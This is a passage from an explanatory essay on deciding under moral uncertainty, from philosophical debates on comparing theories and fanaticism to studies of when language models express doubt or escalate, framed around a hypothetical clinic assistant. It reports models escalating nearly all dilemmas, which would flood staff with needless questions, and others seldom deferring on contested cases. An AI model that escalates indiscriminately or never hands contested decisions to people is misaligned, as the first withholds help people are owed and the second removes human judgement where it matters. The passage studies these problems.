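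Sepielli objects to all methods that impose a comparison on moral theories from outside, because they make the theories' numbers comparable without showing that the values behind those numbers compare in that way. He also rejects Lockhart's argument that giving each theory an equal range of values is fair to the theories, since he thinks theories cannot be treated fairly or unfairly.

Sepielli instead looks for comparisons within a person's own uncertainty. A student who learns about factory farming may come to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. The student thinks that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be less bad than it seemed. Cruelty to humans therefore has the same value on both views the student is considering, which gives the two views a common unit. Staff at the clinic could be in the same position if they agreed about the harm of leaving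 a family unprepared and were unsure only whether a patient's secrecy still matters once he is too ill to be consulted.

Toby Ord and Brian Hedden pointed out, in response to an earlier proposal of Sepielli's, that agreement about some comparisons is not always enough to put two theories on a common scale. Suppose two theories both rank five acts from A down to E. The gaps between neighbouring acts are 1, 1, 4 and 4 on the first theory, and 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the second. On both theories, A is as far above B as B is above C, and C is as far above D as D is above E. But if we multiply the first theory's numbers by 4 so that the two theories have the same gap between A and B, its gap between C and D becomes 16 times as large as the second theory's. Sepielli accepts that for some pairs of theories there may be no comparison, or only one too rough to use.

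In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests using how much a person desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. This provides a single scale, the strength of the person's desires, but makes the result depend on whose desires are used.

Côté (2023) is more pessimistic. In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. The arithmetic in Zanetti's example is still sound, because the example uses a short list of theories with numbers on a shared scale. Côté's result challenges the assumption that such a list and such numbers are available for moral theories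 in general.

### A theory held with 1% confidence

A common scale creates a problem of its own. In another of Zanetti's cases, someone is 49.5% confident in each of two theories, and on both of them option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing. The person then hears of a third theory, on which A is worth 9,999 and C is worth nothing, and gives it a confidence of 1%. The expected values are

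A: 0.01 × 9,999 = 99.99

C: 0.495 × 100 + 0.495 × 100 = 99

The rule now favours A, although the person is 99% confident that A is worthless. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Normalising the theories removes it here. With equal ranges or equal variances, the third theory's value for A shrinks to 100, and A's expected value falls to 1. C scores 99 with or without normalisation. Zanetti imagines someone who is neutral about factual risk but dislikes depending on a questionable model. This person would compare several ways of scaling the theories, see that A's score ranges from 1 to 99.99, and choose C because its score is stable. That choice is prudent if nobody knows how the theories compare, but if they share a unit, rescaling the third theory hides how much is at stake.

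Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume that moral theories score options in a common unit and look for an alternative to maximizing expected value. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right room holds a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the left room. The robot is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It is 1% confident in a theory of absolute duties that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected value is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes to the right room even though it is 99% confident in the theory that favors the left.

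Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the most extreme sense they define. As an alternative, they propose comparing each option's median score, weighted by confidence. Here the robot goes left, because left has a median of −1 and the other option has −2. They also propose a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme scores. In their model, confidence in a theory measures how widely a society accepts it, so they object to fanaticism partly because it is undemocratic. Someone trying to find out which theory is true may have less reason to object, since an unpopular theory could still be correct.

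The median rule's drawback is easier to see when the uncertainty is empirical. In the asteroid case, the median result of building the device is a loss of a million dollars, and the median result of not building it is no loss. Someone who used medians for every kind of uncertainty would leave the Earth undefended. Anyone who wants medians for moral uncertainty and averages for empirical uncertainty therefore needs a reason to treat the two differently, and the lack of a common unit can't be that reason if the median rule already assumes one.

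### Two attitudes to risk

The standard rule treats moral and factual uncertainty differently, as Dietrich and Jabarian show with a pair of options, adapted here to the clinic. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two programmes and is equally confident in two moral standards. The first programme's results are certain, but they are worth 4 under one standard and 0 under the other. The second programme's results are worth the same under both standards, but chance will decide whether they are worth 4 or 0. Each programme therefore has a 50% chance of being worth 4 and a 50% chance of being worth 0.

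Suppose also that both standards are averse to risk. For example, each might score an uncertain prospect at its average value minus half its standard deviation. The second programme has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so both standards score it at 1. Neither standard sees any risk in the first programme, because its results are certain. Expected choiceworthiness is then

disputed value: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

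uncertain results: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

If a third programme were certain to be worth 1.5 by both standards, the rule would rank it below the disputed programme and above the uncertain one. A clinic sure that risk aversion is correct would therefore take a moral gamble but refuse a factual gamble with the same odds and stakes.

This is because the rule takes its attitude to factual risk from the standards but averages over the standards, which makes it neutral about moral risk. Dietrich and Jabarian compare it with three other rules that also maximise an expected value, each of which averages the value of something different across the standards.

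| What the rule averages the value of | Disputed value | Uncertain results |
|---|---|---|
| The option, as each standard scores it (the usual rule) | 2 | 1 |
| The final outcome | 2 | 2 |
| The whole prospect, with moral and factual risk combined | 1 | 1 |
| The prospect that remains once the facts are known | 1 | 2 |

A rule that averages over final outcomes ignores both empirical and moral risk, and one that scores the whole prospect penalises both. Either rule would satisfy someone who thinks it is arbitrary to treat moral risk differently. In a 2018 version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend scoring the whole prospect, arguing that it respects a person's beliefs about how much risk is acceptable.

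All four rules agree only for someone who is certain that an option's value is the expected value of its outcomes, a view that excludes any aversion to risk. Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that many people are certain of this. Ethicists disagree about the correct response even to purely factual risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person and must judge an act with a tiny chance of killing one. The advice to treat moral uncertainty like empirical uncertainty is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which attitude to risk to use for both.

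### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. On Harman's view, which Sepielli calls actualism, what a person ought to do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on whichever moral view is correct. A truck driver who is unsure whether people are standing in front of the truck ought not to drive forward, even if the road turns out to be clear. But if lobsters have no moral claims on anyone, a diner's worry that they might is no reason to order something else.

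Harman describes a father who suspects driving conflicts with the proper role of women and so refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If what he ought to do depended on his confidence in moral claims, his refusal would be right in some sense, and he would have an excuse. Harman thinks the refusal is not right and that false moral beliefs do not excuse people. Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral hedging, arguing that a good person cares about what makes acts wrong, such as harm or disrespect, while someone who hedges seems to care about avoiding wrongness as such.

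Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant probabilities are epistemic and do not report what the father thinks. Someone who says "there's a slight chance of rain" is talking about the rain, and the statement can be mistaken however the speaker feels. Sepielli puts the epistemic probability of the father's claim about women at about zero, so it does not support the father's refusal. This handles the example, but there is no neutral procedure for calculating the probability, so anyone who disputes Sepielli's figure will have to argue about the role of women. Likewise, the designer of a clinic's assistant would have to defend its probabilities and could not justify them just by pointing out that the assistant has them.

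Sepielli's positive argument is that people who want to do what they have most reason to do, but don't know what that is, can't guide their actions by an instruction to follow whichever moral theory is true. They can only make their best try, which means taking into account the chances that different moral views are correct.

Harman accepts that one sense of "ought" depends only on a person's moral beliefs, but considers it uninteresting. She compares it to the case of Nora, who knows that scientists agree the Earth is more than 6,000 years old and that Tom says it is not. Going only by what Tom says, Nora ought to think the Earth is young, but nobody has any use for that "ought". Sepielli agrees about Nora but argues that moral probabilities are different, because people who are unsure what is right need them to act. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about which acts are right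 than about whether guidance for uncertain people is an important part of ethics. Someone programming the clinic's assistant has a practical reason to side with Sepielli, because a programmer cannot carry out the instruction "do whatever is in fact right".

The argument from guidance has its own difficulty, because people can also be unsure which decision rule to use. In Sepielli's example, someone is torn between following the most probable theory, which favours option A, and hedging, which favours option B, but is much more confident in hedging. Suppose they are 80% confident in hedging. Following the more probable rule then leads to B. Averaging over the rules also leads to B if the option each rule favours scores 10 under that rule and the other scores −10, because B averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and A averages −6. The person can therefore be confident in B while still unsure about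 the rules. Sepielli concedes that such agreement is harder to reach with more options and rules, and that someone may end up taking a leap of faith.

### How people respond to the two kinds

Psychologists have begun to test whether people who are not philosophers distinguish empirical from moral uncertainty. Theisen's Heidelberg dissertation, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), describes a questionnaire that measures how much of a person's doubt about a moral issue comes from uncertainty about facts and how much from uncertainty about values. In a first survey, 265 people answered it about a dilemma from their own lives. Their answers fell into three groups: lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about values.

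Theisen and a co-author then had another 402 people read eight scenarios each, varying how certain the facts were and how strongly values conflicted. Making the facts less certain mainly raised the scores for factual uncertainty, and adding a conflict of values mainly raised the score for uncertainty about values. Each change also had a smaller effect on the other kind of score, but this effect weakened when the analysis accounted for how unsure people were overall. People can therefore tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, as Zanetti's reply about the lobster requires, but only imperfectly.

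Most participants in two further studies did not think of moral uncertainty as ignorance of an objective fact. In the first, the most common interpretation was ambivalence. The second more sharply distinguished ambivalence from doubt about something that could be true or false, and more than two thirds of the answers described uncertainty about personal or cultural values. Participants mostly wanted to resolve their doubts by learning about themselves and their own views. People who see moral doubt this way may not find it natural to handle it as they would uncertainty about the weather, though that would not show that their view is correct.

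Theisen and another co-author also tested Harman's claim about excuses. Each of 251 participants chose five acts they considered wrong from a list of 39 and rated how much blame a person would deserve for doing each one. For four of the acts, participants then learned that the person had sincerely believed the act was right, and they could revise their rating. The descriptions varied in whether the person had carefully examined that belief and whether the moral evidence available to them had been misleading. The fifth act served as a control.

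Sincere moral error did not reduce blame overall. Blame ratings fell when the person had been careful and the evidence had been misleading, but not by significantly more than in the control case. Participants were more forgiving when they thought the person was not to blame for the belief or when the moral question was hard. The result fits Harman's view of the father, but it is only indirect evidence about moral uncertainty, because everyone in the descriptions was certain and mistaken. Theisen notes that people may judge a hesitant wrongdoer differently. Sepielli's "best try" could also be sensible without being an excuse.

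None of these experiments examined what people choose when they are unsure themselves. In *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, Theisen, Germar and Funke (2020) planned a more direct comparison, an online study of 200 undergraduates. They proposed that people's judgements would follow the expected-value formula, with each moral position's evaluation of an act weighted by the person's confidence in that position. They intended to compare how uncertain facts affect a purely consequentialist evaluation with how moral uncertainty affects participants' personal evaluations. Four years later, Theisen wrote that theories of how people actually choose under moral uncertainty were still largely missing.

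## What uncertainty measures tell a system about when to ask a person

A rule for deciding under moral uncertainty helps only if a system applies it to the right requests. The clinic's assistant could hand the daughter's request to a member of staff, but something has to trigger the handover. Designers could use the model's uncertainty as the trigger, so that the assistant answers unless that uncertainty is high enough to ask a person. This works only if the model's uncertainty is higher on contested moral questions than on settled ones.

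### Confidence on moral dilemmas

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of 28 language models on 1,367 scenarios. In 687 of them one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as a terminally ill mother asking for help to die. The team asked each question in six forms, sampled the answers repeatedly and measured the entropy of the choices. Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. This is fairly encouraging, because a system that uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask a person needs to be more uncertain in ambiguous cases than in clear ones.

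There were exceptions in both directions. Some of the smallest models were unsure even about clear cases, partly because their answers changed with the wording. Seven larger models, including GPT-4, typically split about 80 to 20 on the ambiguous scenarios. Four of the seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 for every pair. All four favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced these leanings. If so, comparing models from different companies may not reveal that a question is contested, because they may all have learned the same answer.

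In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups dies. They wrote 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as age, the number of people, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the law. They measured a model's confidence by squaring the difference between the probabilities it gave to "Case 1" and "Case 2". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.64, and even odds give 0.

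Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Across dilemmas, most models in Google's Gemma family were confident, while those in Meta's Llama family tended to be hesitant. People's certainty depends more on the question. In the survey that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were divided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

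If a system asked a person whenever its confidence was low, whether it asked would therefore depend mainly on which model it used. A threshold that made a Llama model ask about half of these dilemmas might make a Gemma model ask about almost none. Designers could set a separate threshold for each model, but this would not help much if a model's confidence hardly differs between contested and uncontested dilemmas.

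### What random dropout adds

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less predictable by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They applied it at rates of 5% and 10% to the models' attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others. They then measured the distance between each model's preferences on the nine dimensions and the human averages, where 0 is a perfect match. At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages, seven moved further away and one did not change. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.16. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, improved the most, from 1.81 to 1.30.

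Dropout also raised total entropy and mutual information while leaving conditional entropy largely unchanged. In the standard entropy decomposition, a rise in mutual information would mean more epistemic uncertainty. But Kwon and colleagues average over dilemmas, not over models:

entropy of the average answer = average entropy on each dilemma + mutual information between dilemma and answer

The mutual information between a model's answer and the dilemma it faces measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. Three hypothetical models show how this differs from doubt. Suppose the larger group is in Case 1 half the time and in Case 2 the other half.

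| Invented model | Total entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spares the larger group, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks a case at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers "Case 1" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has the most mutual information and no moral doubt. Dropout barely changed the conditional entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about a given dilemma, so the experiment does not show that the models became more morally uncertain. One possible explanation is that dropout weakened a tendency to favour one case label, which would move a model from the third row towards the first. Another is that the random disturbance affected dilemmas differently, so that answers varied more for reasons unrelated to morality. To estimate epistemic uncertainty with dropout, researchers would normally run the same dilemma many times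 and treat each randomly altered network as a member of an ensemble.

The closer match with people is not evidence of moral doubt either. Random disturbance tends to weaken strong preferences, so a model with more extreme preferences than people have will move towards the human average even if its judgement is no better. This cannot fully explain the results, since Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group before dropout was applied and the larger one afterwards. But Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout worsened the match on some dimensions, including age and species, and that more variable choices may be undesirable when the stakes are high. At the clinic, dropout might bring the assistant's answers closer to the staff's on average without showing which requests it should hand over to them.

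### Giving a model the option not to decide

Designers could instead let the model output "can't decide" as an answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models released in 2024 and 2025 on which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice for the pair. For the eight models in this comparison, each run 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

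That gap does not show that the models lacked doubt, because the human figure includes lasting differences between people, whereas running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times. A second test measured doubt more directly by adding the option of flipping a coin, which the models chose much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" changed little for most models. In another test, the models matched people when one patient was clearly the better candidate, but often went against the majority when people were divided. The models were therefore decisive in the cases where a person might have wanted to be asked.

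Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach four open models to express indecision by training them on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. The models gave indecisive answers only after this training, and often in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of those answers, the person had made a choice. When the person had been indecisive, the models failed to give an indecisive answer more than 75% of the time.

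Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because the models' input did not identify the person whose answer they had to predict. Suppose everyone flips the coin on a random fifth of the pairs. A model that also flips it on a random fifth will match the overall rate but miss 80% of people's coin flips. In the earlier test, people's indecision was spread fairly evenly over the pairs, so there may have been little for a model to learn about which pairs make people hesitate.

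*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found the opposite behaviour. Six models could either decide a self-driving-car dilemma or escalate it, and they escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was also in the kidney study, where it went against the majority in only 0.2% of its choices and seldom took the coin. It escalated at least 97.7% of the car dilemmas. The two studies used different dilemmas, options and instructions, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. But a model asked to say when it is unsure could ask for help almost never or almost always, depending on how the request is phrased.

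*Act or Escalate?* interprets the high escalation rates as appropriate because the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. However, a model that escalates nearly everything does not distinguish dilemmas that divide people from those most people agree on, such as whether to save more lives.

### One model counted as an ensemble

A clinic would probably run a single language model, which creates a difficulty for any trigger based on epistemic uncertainty. In the entropy decomposition, a single model's forecast is also the average forecast, so

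epistemic uncertainty = H(forecast) − H(forecast) = 0

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that if a single model is treated as the whole ensemble, all its uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even when the real cause is missing knowledge. Suppose a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe with a drug that came out after the assistant's training, and the assistant puts the chance at 50%. The formula gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. A designer who trusted it would see no reason to look the drug up.

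Researchers have developed several substitutes for a true ensemble. They can train several small sets of extra weights for the same model, or question the model repeatedly while feeding its earlier answers back to it. They can also examine the model's internal activity, and Lin and colleagues report that this can help separate unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. These methods are promising for the drug, but less so for the daughter's request. If designers train every set of extra weights on the same answers about confidentiality, the resulting models will probably give the same answer.

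Lin and colleagues, like Azizi, recommend asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and searching or deferring when knowledge is missing. Their scheme adds three sources of uncertainty specific to agents: unreliable tools, early mistakes that affect later steps, and misplaced trust in other agents. It leaves out doubt about values. An assistant built on it might treat the daughter's request as ambiguous and ask her what she means, or treat it as a gap in knowledge and search the records again. Deferring to staff would suit the request better, but a single model whose epistemic uncertainty is always zero would never defer.

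### Sending different uncertainties to different places

The most explicit system for acting on the two kinds of uncertainty recognises emotions in photographs of faces. To build it, Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five models on photographs, each labelled by ten people. The system first checks epistemic uncertainty and, if it is high, rejects the photograph as unfamiliar and sends it for human review. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the system "defers", which here means reporting that the expression is ambiguous. Otherwise it names the emotion.

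The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with how much annotators disagreed about a face, so it captured much of what it was meant to measure. But the epistemic estimate also correlated with that disagreement, at 0.59, and was only moderately good at its own task of telling damaged images from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it averaged 0.70 for the most severe damage and close to 0.5 for some milder kinds. It did better on pictures with no face, scoring 0.75.

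This overlap had a large effect on the routing. At a setting that rejected 70% of damaged images, the system kept 18% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces. A system that used one confidence score kept 9.8%, so Inoshita and Ueno describe theirs as about 1.8 times better. But a score unrelated to ambiguity or damage would have rejected both groups equally and kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. At this setting, the epistemic estimate therefore rated ambiguous faces as more unfamiliar than damaged ones, and most of them went to human review for the wrong reason.

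Even a perfect version of the system would be a doubtful guide to moral cases. In the study, it predicts how people see a face, so reporting that they see it differently fully answers the question. But telling the daughter that opinions differ about confidentiality does not settle whether she should hear the diagnosis. The system also sends unfamiliar cases to people and handles ambiguous ones itself, while at the clinic, the requests that divide everyone are the ones that most need a person.

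A more direct approach is to train a model to predict disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small language models to state a confidence that matches the share of annotators who chose each label. On sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, the correlations with people's answers were between 0.70 and 0.79. The training transferred poorly to other tasks. A model trained on sentiment had a correlation of 0.36 on sarcasm, compared with 0.34 without training, and one trained on sarcasm did slightly worse on offensiveness than the untrained model. Training on one task reduced the average error on the others, perhaps because it made the models less extreme in general. A clinic that wanted such a measure would probably have to collect several people's answers to its own kind of request.

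People may also disagree about whether a model has recognised a moral conflict. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Ryan SangBaek Kim (2026) had three trained raters judge whether 1,500 responses to conflicts such as privacy against preventing harm had stopped engaging coherently with the conflict. A response might do this by retreating into generic reassurance, for example. Pairs of raters agreed hardly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this inconsistent would be a poor basis for teaching an assistant when to ask a person.

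### Four requests at the clinic

The measures are easier to compare on requests that vary the facts and the values separately. Everyone agrees about what matters in the first two requests below, but not in the last two.

1. A patient asks for a common treatment that works for about half of patients like him and has few side effects.
2. A patient asks whether a painkiller is safe with a drug that is too new for the assistant to know about.
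3. The daughter asks for her father's diagnosis. Such requests are common, and the staff have already established that there is no consent form and that he can't be consulted.
4. The daughter asks for the result of her father's new type of genetic test, which may reveal something about her own health. The assistant knows little about the test.

The table compares an ensemble, a density measure (how far a request lies from the training examples) and a disagreement measure (how divided people would be). The prediction target is whether the assistant should do what the person asks. The entries are inferred from how the measures work, not from experiments.

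| Request | Ensemble | Density measure | Disagreement measure | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiar facts, settled values | Models agree | Familiar | Low | Act on the odds |
| 2. Unfamiliar facts, settled values | Models probably disagree | Unfamiliar | Unreliable | Look it up |
| 3. Familiar facts, unsettled values | Models may well agree | Familiar | High, if it learned from individual answers | Ask |
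| 4. Unfamiliar facts, unsettled values | Models probably disagree | Unfamiliar | Unreliable | Look it up, then ask |

In the first request, it is uncertain whether the treatment will work, but not whether to offer it. In the second, a density measure works as designers intend, because the unfamiliar element is the new drug, which is also what needs checking. If there is no published answer, the assistant should ask a pharmacist.

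The third request is the most likely to be missed. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who have considered such requests would withhold the diagnosis. If designers train five models only on the majority's choice, and the majority always favors withholding, each model might assign a 98% probability to withholding being right. Total uncertainty is then 0.14 bits, and nothing suggests a problem. If the designers keep every individual answer, each model will predict a 60% chance that a person would withhold. Total uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits, but all of it is aleatoric, so a system that asks only when epistemic uncertainty is high won't ask. The density measure won't help either, since the assistant has processed hundreds of similar requests.

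The experiment with faces is a reason to be less sure of this prediction. Its five models learned only from majority labels, but their aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose where annotators disagreed. Similar faces had presumably received different majority labels, which left the boundary between labels unclear. The same could happen with requests for a diagnosis if the majority sometimes favours telling the family. An ensemble might then flag the daughter's request, but largely by accident, and a designer who took the flag to mean that the case was unfamiliar would collect more cases.

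The fourth request looks safer because several measures would flag it. But once the assistant has looked up the test, the facts become familiar and the measures may stop flagging the request, which is then another version of the third. A system that treats a successful search as resolving all its uncertainty would answer without asking anyone.

Only the disagreement measure responds directly to the third request, but annotators may also disagree about style or unstated facts, and they may all share the same moral mistake. Designers could reduce the problem of unstated facts by applying the philosophers' test for moral uncertainty to the survey. They could tell annotators that there is no form, that the father cannot be consulted and that the law permits either choice, and then ask what the assistant should do. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values.

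### What a question is worth

Asking has drawbacks, so a system should ask only when it expects the value of the answer to outweigh them. The three placements of moral uncertainty lead to different estimates of that value. Suppose the assistant is 60% confident that it should withhold the diagnosis, and that either mistake has a loss of 10. Withholding without asking then has an expected loss of 4. If a staff member is right about such cases 80% of the time, independently of the assistant's evidence, following their answer lowers the expected loss to 2.

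| Where moral uncertainty goes | Worth of asking, if staff are right 80% of the time | Worth of asking, if staff are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| With ignorance | 2 | 0 |
| With noise | 0 | 0 |
| In its own category | 2, plus any value in having a person decide | Only the value in having a person decide |

If moral uncertainty is ignorance, staff are worth asking because they may know better. If the time and delay of asking count as a loss of 0.5, asking is worthwhile in the first column but not in the second. Lin and colleagues mention learning-to-defer methods that account for the expert's error rate, but for moral questions that rate is unknown. On this view, the assistant should also need to ask less often over time, because it can use what staff say about the weight of confidentiality when it replies to the next family.

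If the assistant treats the 60/40 split as noise, it will never ask for another opinion, because one more would give it no useful information. Treating the split as noise therefore requires the fewest resources and is the least likely to reveal a mistake.

Treating moral uncertainty as a separate category allows the assistant a reason to ask staff that does not depend on their being right more often. Staff can answer to the family for the decision, and patients may have agreed to let the clinic's staff make such choices but not its software. This reason may apply to each new family, so the assistant need not ask less often over time. Designers still have to decide how much weight to give it. Without a limit, the assistant would have a reason to refer every request with a moral side to staff, and those are a large share of requests at a clinic.

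Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 requests a day and 50 of them involve an unsettled question of value. An assistant that escalated 90% of requests, as some models did with car dilemmas, would send staff 900 questions. At five minutes each, these would take 75 hours a day to answer, and at most 50 of them would need a moral judgement. Staff who see so many unnecessary questions may begin to approve the assistant's suggestions without reading them. Every question also delays a reply and shows a patient's details to one more person.

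The harm from asking too rarely is harder to see. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models that seldom defer may push users towards firm decisions where they would otherwise have hesitated. The clinic could avoid some of both kinds of harm by asking staff in advance how to handle a type of request. They might agree, for example, that the assistant should refer every request from a relative when there is no consent form. The assistant would then only need to recognise that type of request, a factual task that existing measures handle better. It would still need some other trigger for moral questions that nobody had anticipated.
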